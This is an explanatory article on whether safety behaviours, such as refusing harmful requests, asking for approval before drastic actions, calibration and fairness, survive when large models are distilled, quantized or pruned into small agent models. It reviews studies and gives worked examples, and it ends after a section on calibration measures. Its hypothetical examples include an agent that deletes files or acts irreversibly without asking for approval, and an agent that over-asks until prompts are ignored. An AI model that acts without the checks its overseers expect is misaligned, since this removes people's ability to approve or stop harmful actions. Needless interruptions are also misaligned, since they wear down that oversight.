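# Do Safety Behaviors Survive Distillation into Small Agent Models?

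## How small agent models are made and what it means for safety to survive

A small agent model is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to do things like search files, run commands and send messages. "Small" here means roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers like this size because the model runs on a laptop or a phone, costs little to use and can keep a user's data on the device. They usually make such a model capable through distillation, which means training the small model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities, answers or action sequences of a larger one (the teacher). Often they then compress the student so that it takes up less memory.

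The published scores for these models mostly measure skill in mathematics, coding and tool use. But a teacher model may also decline harmful requests, express doubt when it has reason to, or stop and check with a person before doing something drastic. Whether the student learns these behaviors along with the skills has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the student is compared with.

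### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share.

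Ordinary training pushes the model toward the one token that came next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution instead, which they called soft targets, because the wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot. The student can learn something from that ratio about how the teacher generalizes.

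For language models, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at each token as

$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_a p^T_a \log p^S_a$$

where $p^T_a$ and $p^S_a$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $a$, both at temperature $\tau$. Minimizing this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, $\sum_a p^T_a \log (p^T_a / p^S_a)$. The divergence is zero when teacher and student agree exactly, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher favors. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the strength of the training signal roughly steady when the temperature changes.

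Suppose a teacher model, about to deal with a file, assigns probabilities of 90% to "delete", 9% to "ask" and 1% to "list". Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%, which gives the student a much stronger signal about the less likely options.

Hinton and colleagues tested soft targets on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on 3s, which were only about a tenth of the test. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias toward answering "3" was far too low. Raising that bias cut total errors to 109, with 14 on 3s. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft targets on other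 digits, but it gave that answer too rarely. This is a toy case, but it suggests that rare safety behavior could fail in a similar way, with the student retaining most of the relevant knowledge but acting on it far too rarely.

Soft targets require access to the teacher's probabilities, which a developer working from a closed model may not have. It is easier to collect answers the teacher wrote and fine-tune the student on them as if they were human examples. In the file example, about nine in ten of those answers would be "delete" and one in ten "ask", so with enough samples the student could still learn these proportions. Filtering can distort them, because a developer who keeps only the samples that finished the task may throw out those in which the teacher stopped to ask.

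There is another problem with teacher-written text. In training, the student always continues the teacher's words, while in use it continues its own, mistakes included. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, and on-policy distillation as the remedy: the student generates the text and the teacher scores it token by token. In the version that *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the score for a token $y_t$ is

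$$\Delta_t = \log p^T(y_t) - \log p^S(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditioned on everything written so far. If the teacher finds the token likelier than the student did, the update reinforces it, and if the teacher finds it less likely, the update suppresses it. Scoring only the token the student actually wrote is the most common form, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). A costlier form compares the two models on several candidate tokens at each step.

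If the student never asks for approval at some step, the teacher has no request to reward. The teacher can make the deletion the student did write less likely, which makes other actions more likely, but the score doesn't specifically raise the chance of asking. Comparing several of the student's most likely tokens helps only if one of them would begin a request.

Compression happens after training and needs no teacher model. Quantization stores the trained weights at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Pruning removes weights or whole layers.

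### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. Luo, Wang and colleagues formalize this loop in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*. The model reads the task and a first observation, then chooses an action, typically a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, or harness, runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model keeps choosing actions until it completes the task, fails or runs out of budget. The recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is called a trajectory.

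Their worked example is a coding agent that has to make a program run with a new version of a library. The agent reproduces the failure and replaces the missing function everywhere. The full test suite then shows that the change broke something else, so the agent undoes it, writes a small local fix and runs all the tests again. The agent can recover because it can restore the earlier code. Many agent actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so a single missed check can matter more in an agent than in a chatbot.

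Trajectories also complicate training because much of their text comes from tools, not the teacher. *AgentTune* (2026) gives the student the tool results as input but excludes them from the loss, so the student learns the decisions without learning to recite retrieved passages. With a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student, this masking brought first-attempt success on CUAD, a legal benchmark, to 45.8%, 4.8 points higher than training on the unmasked trajectories. *SWE-OPD* (2026) does something similar for on-policy distillation of coding agents. The teacher and student receive the same history of responses and tool outputs, and the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote.

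### Two pipelines in detail

Much of the research on safety after distillation uses two families of models, and how their developers made them affects how to interpret the results.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the first family together with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned six open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 samples for two to three passes. About three quarters of the samples were mathematics and code. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. It did not train the six models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though it expected that doing so would have improved them.

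The students' reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, before the later stage of reinforcement learning that trained the final model to be harmless as well as helpful. The students therefore learned from a model that is not quite the R1 that people test for safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found no documented safety-specific training for the students themselves (their safety scores are discussed under refusal after distillation). Nearly all the samples were single exchanges, and R1 could not use tools at that point, so results on these students are evidence about reasoning models and apply to agents only by analogy.

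Qwen3-8B was instead trained by distillation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained its smaller models first on teacher-written outputs and then by on-policy distillation. The report lists the teacher as either a 32-billion- or a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model; Yamaguchi and colleagues say the larger one taught the 8B model. The larger models went through two stages of reinforcement learning that the 8B model skipped. The second stage rewarded more than 20 kinds of task, including tool calling, and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on an in-house tool-use test from 70.4 to 85.5. The 8B model could acquire the effects of that stage only by imitating its teacher.

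On-policy distillation is attractive because, in the team's own comparison, it scored higher than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours. Both methods started from the same partly distilled 8B model, which scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Agent models released in 2026 were made with a mix of methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an on-device agent model, well above the 10-billion-parameter line, that was trained by on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark. It reports that this worked better than reinforcement learning alone at that size. The announcement *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) describes training a 2.6-billion-parameter tool-calling model with reinforcement learning inside popular agent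 harnesses. It also claims the model runs in under 2.5 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what the weights alone would need at 16 bits. Uraion Labs' *Uraion-Agent-Small* is a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for tool use from an existing Qwen model and available in 4-bit form. A small agent on someone's phone may therefore have been through several of these steps, and each could have removed some of its safety behavior.

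### The behaviors at stake

Suppose the owner of a laptop tells a small agent to clear out duplicate photos.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the photos the agent is 90% sure are duplicates, about 90% should be duplicates. Rare-case behavior is what the agent does in situations that seldom came up in training, such as a folder where the supposed duplicate is the only copy that still opens. Fairness here mostly means that errors fall evenly across groups of people. An agent that mishandles files with Arabic names more often than files with English names is unfair in this sense, even if its overall error rate is low.

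Refusal means declining a request or action because it is harmful. The agent should refuse, for example, if the owner tells it to get into a roommate's account and delete the photos there. Asking means pausing so that a person can approve an action before it happens, and the action may be legitimate. For example, the agent can permanently empty the trash if the owner agrees. An agent can under-ask, acting when it should have checked, or over-ask, interrupting about every blurry screenshot until the owner stops reading the prompts.

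### Three things "survive" can mean

Whether one of these behaviors survived distillation depends on what the student is compared with. Researchers compare it with its teacher, with itself before distillation, or with a model of the same size that learned without a teacher. The invented figures below are for one behavior, asking, and assume that all four models rarely ask unnecessarily, and at the same rate.

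| Model | Tasks completed | Asked when approval was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 95% |
| Student after distillation | 78% | 70% |
| Student before distillation | 50% | 40% |
| Same-size model trained without a teacher | 70% | 80% |

The student's rate of asking is 25 points lower than its teacher's but 30 points higher than its own rate before distillation. Someone who ran only the second comparison would report that distillation improves safety. The student also completes more tasks than the same-size model but asks less reliably.

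Each baseline suits a different decision. Someone replacing a large agent with a small one cares about the gap between student and teacher, whatever its cause. But that gap combines the effects of distillation and size, since a small model might ask questions poorly however it was trained. Comparing the student with its earlier self holds size fixed and shows what the added training did. This comparison can also make distillation look safer than it is, because the starting model may have had little safety to lose. Most of the R1 students began as base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants. The 70-billion-parameter student began as a finished assistant, so its before-and-after comparison isn't equivalent to the others. Comparing the student with the same-size model comes closest to isolating the teacher's contribution, provided that the two models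 had comparable data and computing power.

That last condition is hard to meet. DeepSeek came fairly close with a 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning without a teacher and 72.6% after distillation. Qwen's similar cost comparison lacks a teacher-free model, because both versions had already learned from a teacher's outputs. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues on language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, distillation could not beat ordinary training once both had enough data or computing power. Some students outperformed their teachers, and past a point a better teacher produced a worse student, so the strongest available teacher may not give the best student. For compression, the choice of baseline is simpler because the uncompressed model is the natural one.

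Small models are worse at most things, so a drop in safety alone would not be surprising. The more worrying possibility is preferential degradation, in which a safety behavior worsens while the model's general performance holds or falls much less. Testing for it requires measuring both against the same baseline, for example by computing retention, the share of the baseline's score that the final model keeps. In the table, the student retains 87% of the teacher's task completion and 74% of its asking, which points to some preferential degradation. The comparison with the same-size model shows this more clearly, since task completion rose and asking fell.

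The gap between safety and capability depends on whether one measures retention or failures, though. Missed requests for approval rose sixfold, from 5% in the teacher to 30% in the student, while failed tasks only a little more than doubled, from 10% to 22%. The difference looks moderate when measured by retention and dramatic when measured by failures, so a claim of preferential degradation should include the raw scores and name the baseline.

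## Rare cases and unequal errors between groups

Training lowers a model's average loss over all its examples, and rare cases have very little weight in that average. Suppose a student learns from 10,000 examples, 20 of which are of some rare kind. Its loss on each example, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. Suppose its loss then rises by 2 nats on each rare example, enough to cut the probability of the right answer from 74% to 10%. This adds 40 nats to the total loss. Lowering the loss by 0.004 nats on each of the other 9,980 examples offsets almost all of that, and it only requires raising a probability from 90% to about 90.4%. The average loss is nearly unchanged, but the student now fails most of the rare cases.

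More generally, if rare cases make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, a loss of $\Delta$ on each of them is balanced by a gain on each common case of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

A model with capacity to spare doesn't have to make this trade, because it can learn the common and rare cases together. A student short of capacity has to do worse on some cases, and doing worse on the rare ones adds least to its average loss. Those rare cases may include an agent's decisions to stop and ask for approval. The distillation losses in the previous section are also averages, so the same argument applies to them.

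Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest a similar explanation for why distilled language models can match their teachers at predicting text and still be less truthful. The training text contains few relevant examples, and the student's limited capacity makes the imbalance worse. They don't test this hypothesis, and their results count slightly against the part about capacity. They applied a small, tightly constrained update to distilled students of 120 to 760 million parameters. It improved the students' scores on truthfulness by 2–5% and on ethical judgment by 5–9%, while their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by at most 1.6%. If the students had lacked the capacity for these behaviors, restoring them should have raised perplexity more, although the improvements were also modest.

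### What pruned image models get wrong

The older and more direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a standard network, while training it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to distinguish real changes from random variation between training runs. They then tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

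| Version of the network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | (baseline) |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantized to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear significant by chance, so the result at 30% pruning means little. The results from 50% upward are far too large to be chance. At 70%, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes shifted relative to it. Some classes gained, but the average drop was much larger than the average gain, so the harm was concentrated in a few classes. An averaged training loss would produce this pattern.

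The damage also depended on how hard the task was. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected only two classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network still had enough weights for such a simple task.

To find the individual images behind these shifts, they collected every image for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about one in ten ImageNet test images. The unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. So pruning mostly changed the answers on images that the unpruned networks already often got wrong.

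Not all of these changes should be counted as lost knowledge. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Classifying 44% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, required telling apart near-identical classes, such as two kinds of crab. In some of these cases, the pruned network's answer may have been as good as the original's.

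In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the network wrongly labeled men as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. They link this difference to the shortage of blond men in the data.

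The raw rates make the result less clear. Pruning raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women, both small changes. The false positives among men are also errors on men who aren't blond, and the data set has many of them. Blond men are the rare group, and the unpruned network already missed 63% of them. Pruning raised this to about 68%. The miss rate for blond women rose more, from 19% to about 27%. With both kinds of error combined, the error rate grew by about a quarter for each sex.

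The evidence on age is stronger. Total errors grew by 36% for people labeled "not young" and by 21% for the young. Among men, the figures were 49% and 8%. Pruning widened gaps between groups here, but whether it widened the gap between men and women depends on which type of error is counted. Most of the harm to the group with the fewest examples was already present before pruning.

### When teacher and student are the same size

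Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because distillation can hurt the hardest cases even when the student is as large as its teacher. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet into another ResNet-34, then compared this student with an identical network trained on the labels alone. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Average accuracy on the worst $k$ classes fell for every $k$ up to 40.

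Student size still made some difference. When each network learned from a teacher of its own size, accuracy on the worst ten classes fell by 0.4 points for ResNet-50, 2.6 for ResNet-34 and 3.8 for ResNet-18, the smallest. The size gap between teacher and student predicted the loss less well. ResNet-18 students lost 3.8 points with a teacher of their own size, 3.6 with a ResNet-34 teacher and only 1.0 with a ResNet-50 teacher.

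Lukasik and colleagues trace the damage to the teacher's own mistakes. To measure them, they used the margin, which is the probability the teacher gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives any wrong one:

$$p^T_y - \max_{y' \neq y} p^T_{y'}$$

A negative margin means that the teacher gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. The test used a version of CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures) in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. When the classes were sorted into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy, the teacher's average margin on test images was negative in five of them. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities also copies these errors, and it generally did even worse than the teacher on those five groups.

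This account also explains why rarity alone doesn't predict the harm. On CIFAR-10 with the same skew, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. A class with few examples can still be easy to recognize, in which case the student can learn something useful about it from the teacher.

The remedy is to trust the teacher less on classes it handles badly. Ordinary distillation of this kind mixes the teacher's probabilities with the true labels, using a single weight $\alpha$ for everything. The researchers' method, AdaAlpha, gives each class $y$ its own weight:

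$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{x|y}\left[p^T_y(x) - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} p^T_{y'}(x)\right]\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and the expectation is an average over held-out examples of class $y$. With many classes the second term is tiny, so the weight is close to the teacher's average probability for the right answer. If this average is 90%, the student learns mostly from the teacher. If it is 10%, the student learns mostly from the labels.

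On the skewed CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst ten classes was 2.3% with labels alone, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with AdaAlpha. Overall accuracy also rose, from 45.4% with ordinary distillation to 48.6% with AdaAlpha. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ordinary distillation lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 23.6% with labels alone to 22.0%, and AdaAlpha recovered most of the loss, reaching 23.2%.

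AdaAlpha needs true labels that don't come from the teacher, and developers who fine-tune a language model on teacher-written answers often have none. They can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, as DeepSeek did, but they usually have no similar check for whether the teacher handled an unusual request well. Without one, the student can only be as good on rare cases as the teacher's answers to them.

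### How a student takes on its teacher's fairness

Distillation can also affect groups of people unequally. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests (collections of decision trees) that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 percentage points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

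A student can even pick up a gap between groups that its own training data would not have given it. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), Ojha, Li and colleagues trained a student network to classify gender from photographs of faces, choosing the racial mix so that its errors were roughly equal across seven groups. They trained a teacher with the same architecture on a different mix, which made it more accurate on average but relatively poor on one group. They then trained the student again on its original photographs, this time also matching the teacher's probabilities. The student's overall accuracy went up. Its accuracy on the teacher's weak group also improved, but by less. These results are averages of two runs.

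If students resemble their teachers, a fair teacher should produce a fairer student. The results of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, fit this well, although their best-known number looks alarming. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet at temperatures from 2 to 10. At temperature 10, the student's accuracy on 408 of the 1,000 classes (41%), relative to its overall accuracy, differed significantly from that of the same network trained without a teacher.

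Those changes went in both directions, and overall accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.8%. As the temperature increased from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which the student differed from its undistilled counterpart rose from 77 to 408, while the number on which it differed from its teacher fell from 314 to 86. Most of the 41% therefore reflects the student moving toward its teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which can be good or bad.

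To test fairness directly, they trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA and compared results for people labeled young and not young, using two measures. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in how often the network detects a smile that is there and the other in how often it reports one that isn't. The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often the network predicts a smile, whether or not there is one. Lower is fairer on both, though a parity gap can also reflect a real difference in how often the groups smile. They ran similar tests on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, with a small language model (DistilBERT) learning from a larger one (BERT) to recognize toxic text.

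| Test and measure | Teacher | Student without distillation | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age: equalized odds | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Smiles, by age: demographic parity | 9.4 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Toxic posts, by gender: equalized odds | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Toxic posts, by race: equalized odds | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The distilled students in this table were trained at temperature 10 for detecting smiles and 9 for detecting toxic posts. All were fairer than the undistilled student, and in two of the four rows the distilled student was also fairer than its teacher. On race, however, the student's gap remained more than twice the teacher's. The gaps between groups mostly shrank as the temperature rose, but this trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly uniform and carry little information.

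The teacher was fairer than the undistilled student in all of these tests, whereas Ojha and colleagues deliberately built a teacher that was less fair. In both cases, the student's fairness moved toward its teacher's. This doesn't explain why some students ended up fairer than the teacher, but it makes measuring the teacher's errors for each group a sensible first check for developers. Raising the temperature is an option only for developers who can train on the teacher's probabilities.

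Even a good teacher may fail to pass on its handling of unusual cases, especially if it is much larger than the student. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied spurious cues, which are shortcuts that work on most training examples but fail on the exceptions. In one of their data sets, pictures of water birds mostly show water in the background, so a network can learn to rely on the background and misclassify a duck on land. They measured the gap in accuracy between ordinary test cases and the exceptions, for a range of image and language classifiers and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on such cues.

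Students generally had lower accuracy than their teachers on both kinds of case, and the smallest students tended to have wider gaps. A larger teacher didn't reliably help, and for the smallest student under ordinary training, it widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were close in size.

Distilled students did better on ordinary cases than models of the same size trained without a teacher, but about the same on the exceptions, where the shortcut fails. On the text data sets, average accuracy on the exceptions differed by no more than a point. Someone who saw only the overall average score would wrongly expect the students to have improved on the exceptions too.

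### Compressed language models: harm in one direction and churn in both

Most of the subgroups so far have been classes or kinds of people, but with compressed language models, researchers can also track which individual answers change. Many answers can change while the overall score stays the same. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 answers turn from unbiased to biased and another 100 turn the other way, a fifth of the answers have changed but the bias score hasn't. This is called churn, whereas harm in one direction means that more answers get worse than get better.

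Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models before and after compression and counted these changes, which they call flips. Across seven standard tests and six quantization methods, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one method, which stored weights in 8 bits, left the answers nearly unchanged. Flips also rose steadily as the researchers pruned more layers or weights, even where accuracy hardly changed.

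The flips cancel out because wrong answers change more often than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer becomes right only if it lands on the one correct option among the other three. The difference in how often they change again involves margins, here the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Quantization adds a little noise to the probabilities, which swaps two options more easily when they are close. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average margin on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

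Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answers to 53 of the questions it had missed. If a third of those 53 changes land on the correct option, it gains about 18 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 1.2 points even though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, slightly more than a third land on the correct option, so accuracy falls even less.

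A model can also change even when its answers stay the same. In *Before the Flip* (2026), Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues quantized a visual question-answering model to 4 bits. Its accuracy barely changed and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the yes-or-no scores behind the answers could still shift.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to bias. They quantized ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each and compared the resulting 50 models with their originals on 13 data sets. Even where a bias score showed no significant change, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. The 21% comes from a conversation test in which another model, LLaMA Guard 3, judged the responses. It may be too high, because LLaMA Guard 3 overcounted changes on some of the open-ended tests.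 Two multiple-choice tests showed flips of 13–14%, and these figures are more reliable because the tests need no judge.

After correction for multiple tests, overall bias scores changed significantly in 11% of comparisons. Scores rose about as often as they fell, and the changes centered on zero. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed 9–13% of bias measures, compared with 2% for quantization to 8 bits.

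Churn can still affect groups unequally. In one test, averaged over all models, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men. For the quantized versions of a single model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The most extreme values were −14.1% and +18.6%, but they come from two different models, and with so many combinations of model and method, the largest changes will be partly due to chance. These results still show that a developer can't infer the effect on one group in one model from an average over many models. Larger models weren't reliably more stable on these measures, though Dutta and colleagues found somewhat fewer flips in larger models on ordinary questions.

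The best predictor of a flip was the original model's uncertainty. Responses changed 10–20% of the time when the model was very unsure and, on most data sets, less than 2% of the time when it was confident. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, flips increased. This suggests that uncertainty partly causes flips, although the training may have changed other things as well.

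The more reliable a behavior was before compression, the more likely churn is to make it worse, because fewer wrong answers can turn right. For example, a model might choose correctly between two options 95% of the time before compression, which then flips 5% of its right decisions and 13% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, about 48 would go from right to wrong and only 6 or 7 the other way, lowering the success rate by 4 points. For a model that started at 60%, the same flip rates would raise it by about 2 points. These flip rates are assumptions, and they may be too high for a very reliable behavior if the model is also confident in its answers. On one test where the models chose the unbiased answer with near certainty, fewer than 1% of responses flipped.

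In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compared four models with their quantized versions. They found that stereotyping and unfairness in generated text tended to rise slightly in the quantized versions, while toxic language became less common. The gaps between groups mostly didn't widen, except for fairness in generated text.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. With one 4-bit method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from 3.8 to 7.0 on a bias score for which zero is ideal. Its MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 63.1% to 64.8%, so this is preferential degradation relative to the uncompressed model. With the same method, Qwen 2.5 14B improved from 2.2 to 1.6. Of the two DeepSeek R1 students in the experiment, the 8-billion-parameter one stayed almost level, at 4.7 against 4.8, and the 14-billion-parameter one rose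 from 2.6 to 3.5.

The most dramatic claim comes from *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), which tested three models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right choice is always "can't be determined". The other two options are a stereotyped answer and a non-stereotyped one, so a model that guesses at random picks the stereotype a third of the time. The table gives the results for Wanda, a pruning method designed to keep the most useful weights.

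| Model | Perplexity: original, 50% pruned, 70% pruned | Stereotyped answers: original, 50% pruned, 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% |

Mistral at 50% pruning is as clear a case of preferential degradation as any in this literature. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which a developer would hardly notice, while stereotyped answers rose by 84%. That put them well above the rate of guessing, so its answers favored the stereotype rather than being random. Gemma and Phi showed the opposite pattern at the same level of pruning, with perplexity rising by 47% and 28% while bias hardly changed.

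All three models look bad at 70% pruning, probably because of a general collapse in performance. Perplexity rose by between 63% and 657%, and the rate of stereotyped answers was at or slightly above chance. Rath and Maliakkal stress that 47–59% of previously unbiased questions drew stereotyped answers at this level of pruning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they ran each question five times and counted it as newly biased if even one answer was stereotyped. A model that guessed independently every time would meet that condition on 87% of the questions. Questions that start with no bias can also only get worse, so even random changes in answers would look like harm.

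Their explanation for Mistral's result resembles the argument about averaged loss. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute size times the strength of the signal that reaches it, $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, and removes those with the lowest scores. It measures the signals on 128 samples of ordinary web text. Weights that help a model recognize that it lacks information may do little on such text, so Wanda could remove them early while barely raising perplexity. The researchers didn't test this, and the results for Gemma and Phi show that the damage isn't inevitable. Pruning an on-device model this way also has little practical benefit, because Wanda sets scattered weights to zero but still stores them. The pruned models took up exactly as much space as the originals and ran no faster.

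BBQ also has a limitation, because a multiple-choice test may miss stereotypes in what a model writes freely. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at several levels of quantization, down to about 1 bit per weight. Its accuracy on BBQ stayed near 97%, but when it answered open-ended questions, an independent judge model found stereotypes in 24% of responses at 4 bits and 27% at 1 bit. That difference is small, and whether compression raises the rate at all depends on the judge. A second judge, from the same model family as the model under test, found far fewer stereotypes but a steady rise, from 4% to 8%. The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of test is much stronger than the evidence for any effect of quantization. Because of that gap, a flat multiple-choice score can't rule out a change in what users read.

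## Whether confidence still matches accuracy

A student model that makes more mistakes than its teacher can still be safe to use if its confidence drops where its accuracy does, because a person can then check the low-confidence cases. If its confidence doesn't drop, nobody knows which cases to check. Distillation can lead to either result, depending largely on what the student learns from.

### Four measures on ten answers

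Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two of those are right.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 75% minus 60%, or 15 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

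where $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The model is off by 10 points in one bin and 20 in the other, so its ECE is 0.15. This equals the overconfidence gap because the model is overconfident in both bins. If it were overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the two errors would partly cancel in the gap but add up in ECE.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

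$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - r_i)^2$$

For these ten answers it is 0.225. Zero is perfect, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

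A second model shows why one measure isn't enough. It also gets six answers right, but it is 60% confident in all ten.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 15 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so no confidence threshold helps find its mistakes. Someone who checks the first model's five least confident answers finds three of its four mistakes. Someone who checks five of the second model's answers finds two mistakes on average. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the first model scores slightly better despite its overconfidence. A developer can allow for a steady 15-point overconfidence by checking more answers.

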